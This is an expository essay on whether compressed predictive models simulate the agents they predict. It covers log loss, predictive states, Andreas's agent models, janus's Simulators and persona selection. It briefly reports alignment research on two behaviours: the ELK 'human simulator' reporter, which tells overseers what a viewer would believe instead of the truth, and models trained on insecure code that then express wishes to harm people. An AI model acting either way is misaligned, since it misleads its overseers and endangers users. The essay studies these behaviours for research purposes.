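# Whether compressed predictive models internally simulate the agents whose behaviour they predict

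## What it means for a predictor to simulate an agent

Predictive models learn by assigning probabilities to what comes next, such as the next word of a text, the next move of a game or the next frame of a video. Much of what they learn to predict is the behaviour of agents, meaning people, animals or programs whose actions depend on what they take to be true and what they are trying to achieve. A model has limited room to store what it learns and limited time to compute each prediction. Researchers disagree about whether these limits lead the model to represent the agents' beliefs and goals, or even to carry out the agents' reasoning. Summaries and rules of thumb may be enough to predict what the agents do.

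*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault with a diamond in it and a camera that a thief can tamper with. The scene can be made into a story in which a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then takes the diamond. A guard has watched the monitor all evening and noticed nothing. Someone asks her whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and a language model that has read the story so far has to predict her next word. The good prediction is "yes", although the story has made it plain that the diamond is gone.

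The model could reach this answer in several ways. It might keep a record of what the guard believes, separate from its record of where the diamond is. It might follow the guard's own reasoning, that the monitor shows the diamond and the camera works, so the diamond is there. Or it might apply a rule of thumb, such as that characters answer according to the last thing they saw. All of these give "yes", so we can't tell from this answer alone which one the model used.

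### Predictors, internal states and log loss

Here, a predictor is a model trained to assign probabilities to what comes next. It computes a large set of numbers from its input, called its internal state, and uses them to compute those probabilities. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the main part of this state is the residual stream, which is a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer of the network adds its results to these lists.

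Training scores the predictor by log loss. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to what happened, the penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and about 10 bits for one thousandth. Suppose that guards in stories like this one say "yes" nine times in ten. A predictor that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 then has an average penalty of 0.47 bits. The average is 1 bit for a predictor that gives 0.5, and 0.68 bits for one that gives 0.99. The average penalty is lowest when the predictor's probabilities match the real frequencies.

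Log loss is also a code length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it measures how many bits are needed to write down the data with the predictor's help, so a better predictor compresses its data better. But log loss depends only on the probabilities. Two predictors that give the same probabilities on every input get the same loss, even if only one keeps track of the guard's beliefs. Any preference for one internal process over another must come from the network's design, the training procedure, or a penalty on what the predictor stores and computes.

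### Three kinds of compression pressure

People use "compression" for at least three such charges, which fall on different things.

Compression can limit the information that the internal state holds about the input. The standard theory of this is the information bottleneck. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the internal state and $Y$ what the predictor has to predict. The ideal state minimises $I(X;Z) - \beta I(Y;Z)$, where $I$ measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another and $\beta$ sets the weight given to information about $Y$. Such a state keeps what helps prediction and drops the rest. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, through its training. Its internal state first gained information about the output, then lost information about the input and slowly approached the theoretical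 bound. Smaller models struggled to compress much in the later stages. Most of these results used single tokens (words or pieces of words) as labels, and none used runs of more than four. The measurement therefore tells us little about facts that a text spreads over several paragraphs, such as who saw what.

Other evidence suggests that models are under only weak pressure to discard facts that the current prediction doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked one-word questions, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. From the models' internal state they could recover almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question never mentioned. They think this is likely because the residual stream passes information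 forward by default and a general-purpose model cannot predict which question will come next. Similarly, a model that only ever had to predict the guard's answers could discard the diamond's real location, but a model of the whole story may need it if the next paragraph follows the thief.

A second penalty applies to the length of the model's own description. The minimum description length principle selects the model $H$ with the smallest total $L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)$, which is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data $x$ using the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that machinery for tracking which characters have seen what takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves half a bit on each prediction about a character who has missed something. After 20,000 such predictions, the savings equal the length of the added description, so a large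 body of text can justify a long description. Ordinary training has no explicit penalty on description length, but the number of parameters limits that length, and practices such as stopping training early or shrinking the weights may act as a rough penalty on complexity.

A predictor's computing time is also limited. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each word it predicts, and it gets more steps only by writing out intermediate work as text or by running its layers repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues account for this limit by defining the best model as the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss among all programs that finish within a given time.

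A shorter program can take longer to run. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that models the world atom by atom, which needs only a few physical laws but must compute an enormous number of variables. Finzi and colleagues tested this trade-off with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off, where a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the row many steps later. One version worked through the intermediate rows in a loop, and the other predicted the final row directly. With little computing power, the direct version did better, and it learned more structure as its computing power increased. Past a certain threshold, the looped version suddenly overtook it, and the total description length fell sharply. The researchers infer from these curves that the direct version had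 probably learned many approximate regularities about moving patterns and their collisions, while the looped version had found the short rule and ran it. They expect such sudden simplification to be uncommon in natural data.

If a person's reasoning were like a rule that is short to state but takes many steps to run, a penalty on description length would favour running it, while a penalty on computation time would favour storing shortcuts. Running it would also use some of the predictor's internal state to hold intermediate results. Human reasoning fits this description less well because it draws on a great deal of knowledge that takes long to describe, although a predictor of human text needs much of that knowledge anyway. A claim that compression favours simulation therefore needs to specify which resource is limited, such as description length, time or internal state.

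### Three meanings of "it simulates the agent"

The phrase is just as ambiguous. Its weakest meaning is that the internal state carries information about the agent. Researchers check this with a probe, a small model trained to read a given quantity from the state. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the list of numbers in the state and training sets $W$ and $b$. For the guard, researchers could write many stories in which she did or did not see the theft, train a probe to tell from the state what she believes, and test it on new stories. The stories must include cases where her belief is false, because otherwise the probe may only be reading where the diamond is.

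A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the prediction uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Fedzechkina and colleagues, also using probes, recovered unmentioned objects, which shows that a state can hold more than the question calls for. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because it may be too simple to find information that is present. And if a probe can read the guard's answer from the state before anyone has asked her, the model need not be planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that decodable information about the future may just be information that helps with the current word.

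A stronger meaning is that the state holds an agent model, a separate record of the agent's beliefs, goals or skill on which the prediction depends. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts how the philosopher Jacqueline Harding drew this line in 2023 by requiring that a representation carry information about something and that the system use that information for its task. To show use, researchers must intervene by changing part of the internal state and checking whether the output changes as expected. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which switches a part off. Individual neurons often help encode several concepts at once, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, so a drop in performance after ablation may have little to do with the concept under study.

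Patching, which copies part of the model's state from one input into its processing of another, gives stronger evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the model then go wrong in a predictable way. If the supposed belief record from a story in which the guard watched the thief leave is copied into the story in which she saw nothing, her predicted answer should switch from "yes" to "no", while the model's predictions about where the diamond really is should stay the same. Probes alone are a poor guide to which parts of the state will pass this test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split internal states into separate features and intervened on those that a probe relied on and those to which the output was sensitive. Many of the probe's features had little influence on behaviour, though a smaller shared set affected both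 the probe and the output.

In the strongest sense, a network simulates an agent when it carries out the agent's reasoning in steps that correspond to the agent's own. The word "simulation" is best kept for this sense. A computation that produces the agent's output without such steps is a shortcut. A network can combine the two. For example, it may hold a real record of the guard's belief and use it, but fill in that record using the rule of thumb about the last thing she saw.

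One can test whether a network simulates an agent by writing the suspected reasoning down as an algorithm and comparing the two under intervention. Looking at the weights will not settle the question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as $\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$. Here $L$ is the network, $H$ the algorithm, $i$ a change to the network, $\omega(i)$ the matching change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ the translation from network states to algorithm states. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm and running that. The guard's reasoning might have a variable for what the monitor shows, another for whether she trusts the camera, and a third for the belief that follows from them. If one patches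 in the trust of a guard who has heard that the camera is faulty, and leaves the monitor variable unchanged, her belief should weaken. A network that relies on the last thing seen should fail this test because no part of it plays the role of trust.

This test is too easy to pass if the translation is unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for working out which of two named people receives something. Allowing only linear translations removes the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true. However, the matching experiments also showed that the translation needed for a perfect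 match became simpler as training went on. A claim of simulation is therefore worth taking seriously when the translation is simple and an equally simple one fails on an untrained copy of the network.

### Where the question arose

Two lines of work raised the question. One is a December 2021 report that Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment. They wanted honest answers from a model that predicts camera footage, and imagined training a reporter, a component that answers questions from the predictor's internal state. Two different reporters could do equally well in that training. A direct translator answers with what the predictor's state implies is true, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. If a diamond has been stolen but the footage still shows it in place,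 and the reporters are asked whether it is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The Center invited solutions early in 2022, and its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes for 197 proposals. One group of proposals would have compressed the predictor's state before the reporter read it.

The other line began later in 2022 with the essay *Simulators*, which started a debate over whether language models are best seen as simulators of the people and scenes in their training text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) connected the two lines, treating the procedure that collects a model's training text as its "camera" on the world. They list several things a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, and a predictive model of the world.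 They favour the last account.

There are three positions on how prediction relates to simulation. The first is that compression forces a good predictor to model the agent, and perhaps to simulate it, because no simpler model predicts as well across many situations. The second is that a predictor can do just as well with summaries and shortcuts, so good prediction is no evidence of simulation. The third is that predicting an agent takes more than simulating it, since the predictor must often infer from the text what the author knew from the start.

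## The case that compression forces a model of the agent

A predictor with unlimited memory could store every word of its input and would never need to single out what anyone believes or wants. Real predictors have to discard most of their input, so the case for the first position starts from the information they cannot discard without predicting worse.

### Predictive states

Two pasts share a predictive state when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. With $x$ and $x'$ for the two pasts,

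$$x \sim x' \iff P(\text{future} \mid x) = P(\text{future} \mid x') \quad \text{for all futures of every length.}$$

Two versions of the vault story that differ only in the colour of the guard's chair share a predictive state if the chair never matters again. If the guard turns round and sees the thief in only one version, the versions are in different states, because what she says and does later will differ.

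The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced these states in 1989 and called them causal states. Their approach, computational mechanics, measures the structure of a process by how much of its past one has to remember in order to predict it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, supplied the missing proofs. They measured the size of a set of states by its entropy,

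$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of being in state $i$. This is the average number of bits of memory that the states take up.

A predictive state is a group of pasts that all give the same forecast, so someone who knows only the state can predict as well as someone who knows the whole past. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

Predictive states are also the smallest summary with this property. Suppose another way of grouping pasts puts pasts from two predictive states in the same group. Its forecast for that group is a weighted average of two different forecasts, which is more uncertain than the two are on average. If the guard says "yes" nine times in ten after one past and one time in ten after another, and the two pasts are equally common, the best forecast after merging them is even odds, and the average penalty rises from 0.47 bits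 to 1 bit. So a grouping that predicts as well as predictive states do never mixes them, except for pasts that have probability zero. Anyone who knows a past's group can therefore work out its predictive state. A quantity that can be worked out from another never has higher entropy, so the grouping takes up at least as much memory as predictive states do. If it takes up exactly as much, it is the same grouping under different labels.

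The result applies to predictors of any design. If a predictor carries only its internal state forward and predicts perfectly, the predictive state can be computed from that internal state. So if the guard's belief affects the rest of the story, the internal state must contain information about that belief. The same holds for a system that writes stories, because being able to predict a process amounts to being able to reproduce it. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) accordingly describes $C$ as the minimum information required to reproduce the process.

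Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem applies only under demanding conditions. The symbols must be discrete, their statistics must stay the same over time, and all the probabilities must be known exactly. The states must also predict futures of every length. If only the next few symbols matter, a predictor can save memory by merging states whose predictions differ only further ahead. A transformer is partly in this position, because at the latest word it only has to give probabilities for the next one, and it can consult its record of the earlier words again at the following step. It may therefore not compute the guard's belief until someone asks her a question. The theorem also does not specify how a network stores the information, so the guard's belief might be mixed in with everything else, with no separate part of the state standing for it.

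### A bettor who leaves early

In a small example, a coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and both biases are equally likely at the start. A bettor watches three flips, which come up tails, tails, heads. He then leaves the room and misses the next four flips, which all come up heads. He keeps betting from outside, and he bets heads with the probability he assigns to the coin being heads-biased.

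Each head multiplies the odds of a heads-biased coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. Only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. If this difference is $d$, the probability of a heads-biased coin is

$$\frac{3^d}{1+3^d}.$$

The bettor saw one more tail than heads, so $d=-1$ and his probability is 1/4. Someone who saw all seven flips has five heads and two tails, so $d=3$ and their probability is 27/28.

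Now take a predictor that saw all seven flips and has to predict his next bet. If it uses its own belief, it gives heads a probability of 27/28, although he bets heads only a quarter of the time. Its average penalty is 3.62 bits per bet. A predictor that used his belief would pay 0.81 bits. The difference is

$$\tfrac14 \log_2 \frac{1/4}{27/28} + \tfrac34 \log_2 \frac{3/4}{1/28} = \log_2 7 \approx 2.81 \text{ bits.}$$

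To avoid this loss, the predictor has to remember the bettor's own $d$ as well as the current one. After three flips his $d$ is $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$, so the extra record needs at most 2 bits. The predictor has to hold those bits for as long as he keeps betting, and it saves 2.81 bits on each bet. (A man leaving a room makes the process non-stationary, but the argument about grouping pasts still works at any fixed moment.)

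The saving is much smaller compared with a better shortcut. A predictor that gave him even odds on every bet would lose only 0.19 bits per bet in this case, and it would need to store nothing about him. Averaged over all the flips he might have seen, the loss is 0.45 bits. Perfect prediction requires the record, but a predictor that has little memory and rarely has to predict such bettors might reasonably omit it.

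If he had stayed in the room, his $d$ would also be 3. One number would then be enough to predict both the coin and his bets, and the predictive state would contain no separate record of what he believes. Compression therefore favours a separate record of an agent's beliefs when they differ from what the predictor's evidence supports and the difference shows in the agent's behaviour. If a predictor is trained only on bettors who never leave, compression does not favour learning such a record, and the predictor may fail badly when a bettor does leave.

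The predictor can keep the record without reasoning as the bettor does. He may have updated his odds after each flip. The predictor could do the same, or it could store the four probabilities 1/28, 1/4, 3/4 and 27/28 and pick the one for his $d$, and its predictive state would be the same either way.

In this example, the predictive state for the flips alone carries the same information as a belief state about the coin, since $d$ fixes the probability of each bias. This is common when a process has a hidden cause. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, explain that the number of predictive states can then be infinite, as it is here if the flips continue forever. They define the states over histories of both observations and actions, so the idea extends to predicting something that responds to one's actions.

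### Separate records for several agents

The memory needed to track agents grows quickly when they interact. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) analyses two agents that each perceive the other's actions, update a hidden memory and then act. An observer sees the actions but not the memories, so it has to keep a belief state about the memories. It could assign a probability to every combination of memories and actions. If each agent has ten possible memories and one of them has two possible actions, this takes $10 \times 10 \times 2 - 1 = 199$ numbers. Keeping a separate belief state for each agent takes only $10 + 20 - 2 = 28$.

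The shorter record loses nothing if the observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent and the observer sees every action. Each memory changes only in response to actions the observer has seen, so learning more about one memory would reveal nothing further about the other. If the observer sees only a coarser version of the actions, its beliefs about the two agents can become dependent on each other, and it may need a larger record. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained transformers on such exchanges and found separate records in them, which the researchers could alter one at a time.

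These numbers give the first position a reason for the records to be separate, which the basic theorem does not provide. But the same paper contains a proof that one can describe any joint process, such as the readings of two neighbouring weather stations, as two agents responding to each other. Separate records inside a predictor are therefore evidence that the data divide conveniently into interacting parts, which may have no beliefs or goals. The observer's uncertainty about an agent's memory also differs from the agent's own beliefs, and it amounts to a record of them only if the memory itself encodes beliefs, as the bettor's $d$ does.

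### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby for the claim that anything which copes well with a system must contain a model of it. Their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", proves a much weaker result than its title suggests.

In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state $S$ of a system with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy, $H(Z)$. If a regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two led to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by switching entirely to the action whose outcome is more common overall. So all the actions a best regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of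 them. The simplest best regulator therefore follows a fixed rule, $R = h(S)$.

In the theorem, "model" means only this rule $h$, which may prescribe the same action in every state. For example, a vault door that stays locked whatever the thief tries is a best regulator if the diamond always stays inside, so by this definition the door is a model of the thief.

The set-up also leaves out what makes predicting an agent difficult. Conant and Ashby's regulator can respond directly to the full state of the system, so it never has to remember or infer anything about it. A predictor of the guard has only the text, from which it has to infer what she has seen. For such a predictor, the theorem implies only that the best simple predictor responds to each situation in a fixed way, which is already true of any network that computes its probabilities without random steps.

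Another of Ashby's ideas, the law of requisite variety, is more useful here. Under this law, a controller's own variety limits how much it can reduce uncertainty. Shalizi and Crutchfield derived a version for prediction, in which knowing the past can't reduce uncertainty about the next symbol by more than $C$, the memory in the predictive states. If knowing the story so far removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol on average, the states must carry at least 3 bits. The bound covers only the amount of memory, so those bits could describe either grammar or the guard's beliefs.

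### Why a table of replies is too large

Besides its memory of what has happened so far, a predictor needs general knowledge of how agents behave, and that knowledge makes its description longer. The most direct way to store it would be a table with an entry for every situation.

The philosopher Ned Block used such a table in 1981 as an objection to the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length and looks up each reply. Block described the test as checking the ability to "produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" (quoted in Shieber 2006). His machine has that ability, yet few people would call it intelligent. A similar table of probabilities could predict a person perfectly without an agent model or reasoning, so Block's objection also applies to inferring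 either from good prediction.

The difficulty with a lookup table is its size. Suppose there are ten sensible things to say at each turn, which is a low estimate. A table for conversations of $n$ turns then needs about $10^n$ entries. For 80 turns, that is about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. Each extra turn makes the table ten times larger, but a program that computes its replies may not need to be any longer.

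Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile Block's objection with the strong impression that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent. He gives up the demand for logical proof. He argues that passing the test can still be statistical proof that the machine has more than the bare ability to respond sensibly, given weak assumptions about which machines could really exist. He thinks giving up logical proof makes no conceivable practical difference.

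The case against a lookup table is even stronger for a trained predictor, because the table's entries would have to come from training text. Almost every long conversation is new after the first few turns, so the table would have no entry for it. A predictor that does well on new conversations must be computing at least part of its answer.

It is less clear what the predictor computes. A program that copied the agent's reasoning would predict the agent, so the shortest program that predicts equally well is no longer than this copy. But it could be shorter, or equally long and entirely different. For example, a table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers would be enormous, so a short program that predicts a careful pupil's answers has to calculate them. It could do so in binary, as a pocket calculator can, without carrying tens as the pupil does. Ruling out the table therefore leaves simulation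 as one of several possibilities.

### Beliefs as a short description

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" gives a reason to expect beliefs and desires among the parts of a short program. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every item. The description may contain errors, and tolerating a few often makes it far simpler. Shalizi and Crutchfield credit him as the first, as far as they know, to put predictors that tolerate error at the centre of an account of what patterns are, but they complain that his account lacks mathematical detail.

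One of Dennett's examples is a chess-playing computer made entirely of cells on a grid, which switch on and off according to a simple rule. One could predict the grid by updating every cell, but it takes far less computation to treat the pattern as a chess player that knows the rules and wants to win, and to work out a good move. This prediction will sometimes be wrong. Dennett thinks that we treat one another in the same way. We ascribe beliefs and desires to people because this predicts what they do with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to track their bodies in physical detail, and the success of the shorter description justifies the ascription.

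A predictor needs fewer rules if it keeps a single record of whether the guard knows about the theft. Suppose there are 50 ways she could learn of it, such as seeing it, hearing the alarm or reading a message, and 50 things she would do differently if she knew. A predictor that linked each cause directly to each effect would need $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ rules. With the shared record, it would need 50 rules for setting the record and 50 for using it. In general, the number of direct links grows with the product of causes and effects, while the number of rules through a shared record grows with their sum. The shared record also lets the predictor handle new combinations of cause and effect. If it learns that a text message can inform her, it can immediately apply this to everything she does when informed.

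This is probably the best argument for expecting an agent model, since it explains why one record should serve many predictions. But it depends on the data being varied. If the guard only learns things by looking at the monitor and only answers one question, a direct rule is just as short as an agent model.

Dennett's reasoning gives less support to simulation. The patterns he describes are in behaviour, and he allowed that two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same person and make different errors, with no deeper fact to show that one was right. Behaviour often fits several combinations of beliefs and goals equally well. A predictor can use beliefs as a short description of what people do without going through the same steps they do.

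### Language models as models of agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied this kind of reasoning to text. He starts from a standard picture of agency in which a person with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ and acts on it, in this case by producing an utterance $U$:

$$(B,D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B,D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I).$$

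The language model is given only the utterances. What someone has written is evidence about their beliefs and desires, which affect what they will write next, so Andreas concludes that a good predictor should learn to infer those beliefs and desires. He claims that the models of his time, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of other agents in the text. He also claims that these representations then influence what the model predicts. Together the claims describe an agent model in the sense used here, although he also calls the process "agent simulation".

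Andreas illustrated them with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, and others believe a different set, B. A third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions by a single author, without labelling the author's type. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. This kind of network reads a text one token at a time and carries its internal state forward.

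Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, the network learned to write articles that are mostly self-consistent. About a third of its articles were consistent with each type of author. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state from articles by A-type authors, it produced A-type text 89% of the time, which is evidence that the network uses the information about author type.

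The 98% is about the best possible result if sets A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each proposition is a single token. An author who draws on both sets will then, by chance, produce five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen. An ideal reader would get only these articles wrong. Since a third of all authors are of this type, the ideal reader is right in 47 cases out of 48, or 98%. Under these assumptions, the network's state held almost everything that the text revealed about the author's type.

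The example also shows how little an agent model may contain. Recording which of three types wrote an article takes at most 1.58 bits. What each type believes is part of the network's general knowledge, which it can reuse for every article. The "authors" pick propositions at random from a list, without pursuing goals or drawing inferences, so three machines printing from three lists would produce the same data. The network learned a hidden cause of the text, as expected from the theory of predictive states, but the experiment cannot distinguish a model of an agent from a model of any other hidden cause.

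Andreas also drew on experiments with real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In a later experiment, Lin and colleagues asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt gave examples of truthful answers and described the person answering as a careful professor. It fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the questions. The models evidently had some of the right answers available and gave them more often when the prompt suggested an author who would give right answers.

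Andreas regards such findings as covering only a small part of what a full agent model would contain. He also gives a reason to doubt that the models of the time could simulate agents in the strict sense. Planning algorithms often search through many branching possibilities with no fixed limit on the number of steps, and a model with a fixed number of layers cannot in general do the same. The model can write out intermediate steps, but these take up room in the text that it could otherwise use to describe the agent.

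The essay *Simulators*, which the pseudonymous writer janus published in the same year, uses "simulation" differently. janus compares a language model to a law of physics for text. The model supplies a rule for continuing a text, and applying the rule repeatedly produces a scene with characters. These characters, which janus calls simulacra, can have goals and be clever or foolish. The rule need not have goals of its own, just as the laws of physics do not have the goals of the people they govern. On this view, anyone asking what "the model" believes about the diamond should specify which character or narrator they mean.

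In this picture, the simulation is the unfolding text, and its state at any moment is the words written so far. janus's comparison is therefore compatible with a network that works entirely by shortcuts, as long as it produces text in which the guard seems to have a mind. The comparison does not imply that the network contains a copy of the guard's mind and runs it between words. Reading the essay as a theory of what happens inside the network adds a claim that needs its own evidence.

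In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend these ideas to AI assistants, acknowledging the influence of Andreas and janus. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They argue that to predict text accurately, a model must learn the patterns of thought behind it, and especially models of agents, which they call personas. Their example is a story that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write before it had any training as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They say that writing this requires modelling what Linda and David believe and want. The story alone can't establish that, because a model that had learned how plots about rivals usually go might write the same thing.

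Their more distinctive claim concerns what happens when developers train such a model to be an assistant. The model has already learned a range of personas, and each training example serves as evidence about which of them the assistant is. If the assistant answers a request $x$ with $y$, the training in effect updates the probability of each persona by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona}).$$

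This would explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. *The Persona Selection Model* includes an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states. A shared record of who is speaking and when would produce this result, unlike separate rules for birds and geography. However, a record that the text is old, with no speaker represented, would also produce it.

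A second group of experiments comes closer to distinguishing a model of the speaker from a record of the kind of text. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code unasked is evidence of malice, while writing it on request is evidence only of following instructions. This explanation fits the results well, and a record of "texts that contain insecure code" could not account for the difference. A simpler possibility is that an explicit request already makes insecure code a likely reply, so training on it changes the model less, and the side effects may be smaller for that reason alone.

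## The case that good prediction needs no simulation

The insecure-code results can be explained with or without assuming that the predictor contains a model of the speaker. Supporters of the second position expect the same to be true of most results. They can accept that a good predictor keeps whatever would change its forecasts, but they deny that it must therefore record an agent's beliefs and goals, or reach its forecast the way the agent reaches a decision.

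### Differences that never show in behaviour

A bettor who always bets heads may follow every flip and believe that the coin favours tails, or he may ignore the coin. His next bet is heads either way. Once a predictor has learned his habit, it needs no record of what he has seen, whereas a predictor of the bettor who left early does need one.

Similarly, suppose one guard believes the diamond is safe, while another is the thief's accomplice and will say it is safe whatever happens. If the two would say and do the same things in every possible continuation, their stories share a predictive state. A predictor with the smallest sufficient state then does not record whether the guard is mistaken or lying. This follows from the same theorem that supports the first position.

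However, few differences stay hidden in varied data. The accomplice may have a scene alone with the thief, or someone may ask the bettor what he thinks of the coin. If such scenes can occur, a predictor has to keep track of the difference from the point where it appears in the text. Real networks may also keep more information than they need, as the vision-language models did with objects that weren't mentioned in any question.

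Training rewards a model for tracking a distinction only when that distinction affects a prediction, which can be rare. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified game of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns and may choose any column that isn't full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh makes only legal predictions until a column fills up. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

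A predictor can leave out even more if it has to predict only an agent's surroundings. A waiter doesn't need to know how the cook prepares a dish, only how long it will take. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, use this example to introduce influence-based abstraction. The method starts from the other agents' policies (the rules they act by) and works out how these affect the part of the world that one agent deals with. It adds this influence to a small model of that part, and the agent plans with the small model alone. Oliehoek and colleagues prove the resulting plan is as good as one made with the full model, provided the agent remembers the relevant parts of its own history.

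In the vault story, a predictor that only had to follow the thief could record how likely the guard is to look up at each moment without recording why. Calculating those probabilities requires the guard's policy, and so some model of her. A predictor might instead learn them directly from many examples, but they would hold only while the guard kept to her habits. If she heard about a burglary next door and began to check the monitor more often, a predictor that had stored only her usual intervals could not adjust at once, unlike one that linked her checking to her worries.

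### One answer, several ways to compute it

When behaviour does depend on a belief, the predictor has to store some information about that belief, but many different computations can produce that information. For the bettor who left early, a formula, a table and a flip-by-flip update of the odds all give the same probability, so log loss cannot distinguish between them.

A limit on computing time may favour a shortcut over simulation, even when the agent's own method is simple. An agent that updates its odds after each coin flip takes one step per flip, in sequence. A transformer can instead count all the flips in parallel, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers. Chess networks that choose strong moves without search suggest that shortcuts can also replace much longer reasoning.

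The agent's mistakes and habits of thought weaken this argument, because they leave traces of its reasoning in its behaviour. Suppose the bettor settles on his answer as soon as $d$, the number of heads minus the number of tails, reaches 2 or $-2$, and ignores all later flips. After heads, heads, tails, tails, tails, he puts the probability that the coin is biased towards heads at 9/10. After tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, he puts it at 1/10, although both sequences contain two heads and three tails. The numbers of heads and tails are no longer enough to predict him, and going through the flips in order, as he does, becomes an obvious method. But a predictor could instead compute all the running totals at once and find the first that reaches 2 or $-2$. An agent's quirks rule out some shortcuts and make others longer, so they may make simulation more likely, but they never make it necessary.

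### When a record costs more than it saves

A predictor that may lose a little accuracy in exchange for a smaller state can also drop differences that do show in behaviour. With the past as the input and the future as what has to be predicted, the information bottleneck selects the state that minimises

$$I(\text{past};\text{state}) - \beta\, I(\text{state};\text{future}).$$

If $\beta$ is 10, removing one bit of uncertainty about the future is worth ten bits of memory. A very large $\beta$ recovers predictive states, and a small one gives cruder summaries.

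Suppose that 90% of writers answer "yes" to a certain kind of question half the time, and the other 10% answer "yes" 60% of the time. The text so far reveals which type the writer is. Let $H(p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about something that happens with probability $p$. Storing the type then costs $H(0.1) = 0.469$ bits. Without it, the predictor can only give "yes" its overall frequency of 51%. On one answer, the record saves

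$$H(0.51) - \big[0.9\,H(0.5) + 0.1\,H(0.6)\big] \approx 0.9997 - 0.9971 = 0.0026 \text{ bits.}$$

Storing the type exactly therefore beats storing nothing only if $\beta$ is more than about 179, though a deliberately unreliable record would be worth keeping at a somewhat lower value. If $\beta$ is much lower than 179, the best predictor treats everyone as a writer who says "yes" 51% of the time, although no actual writer does so.

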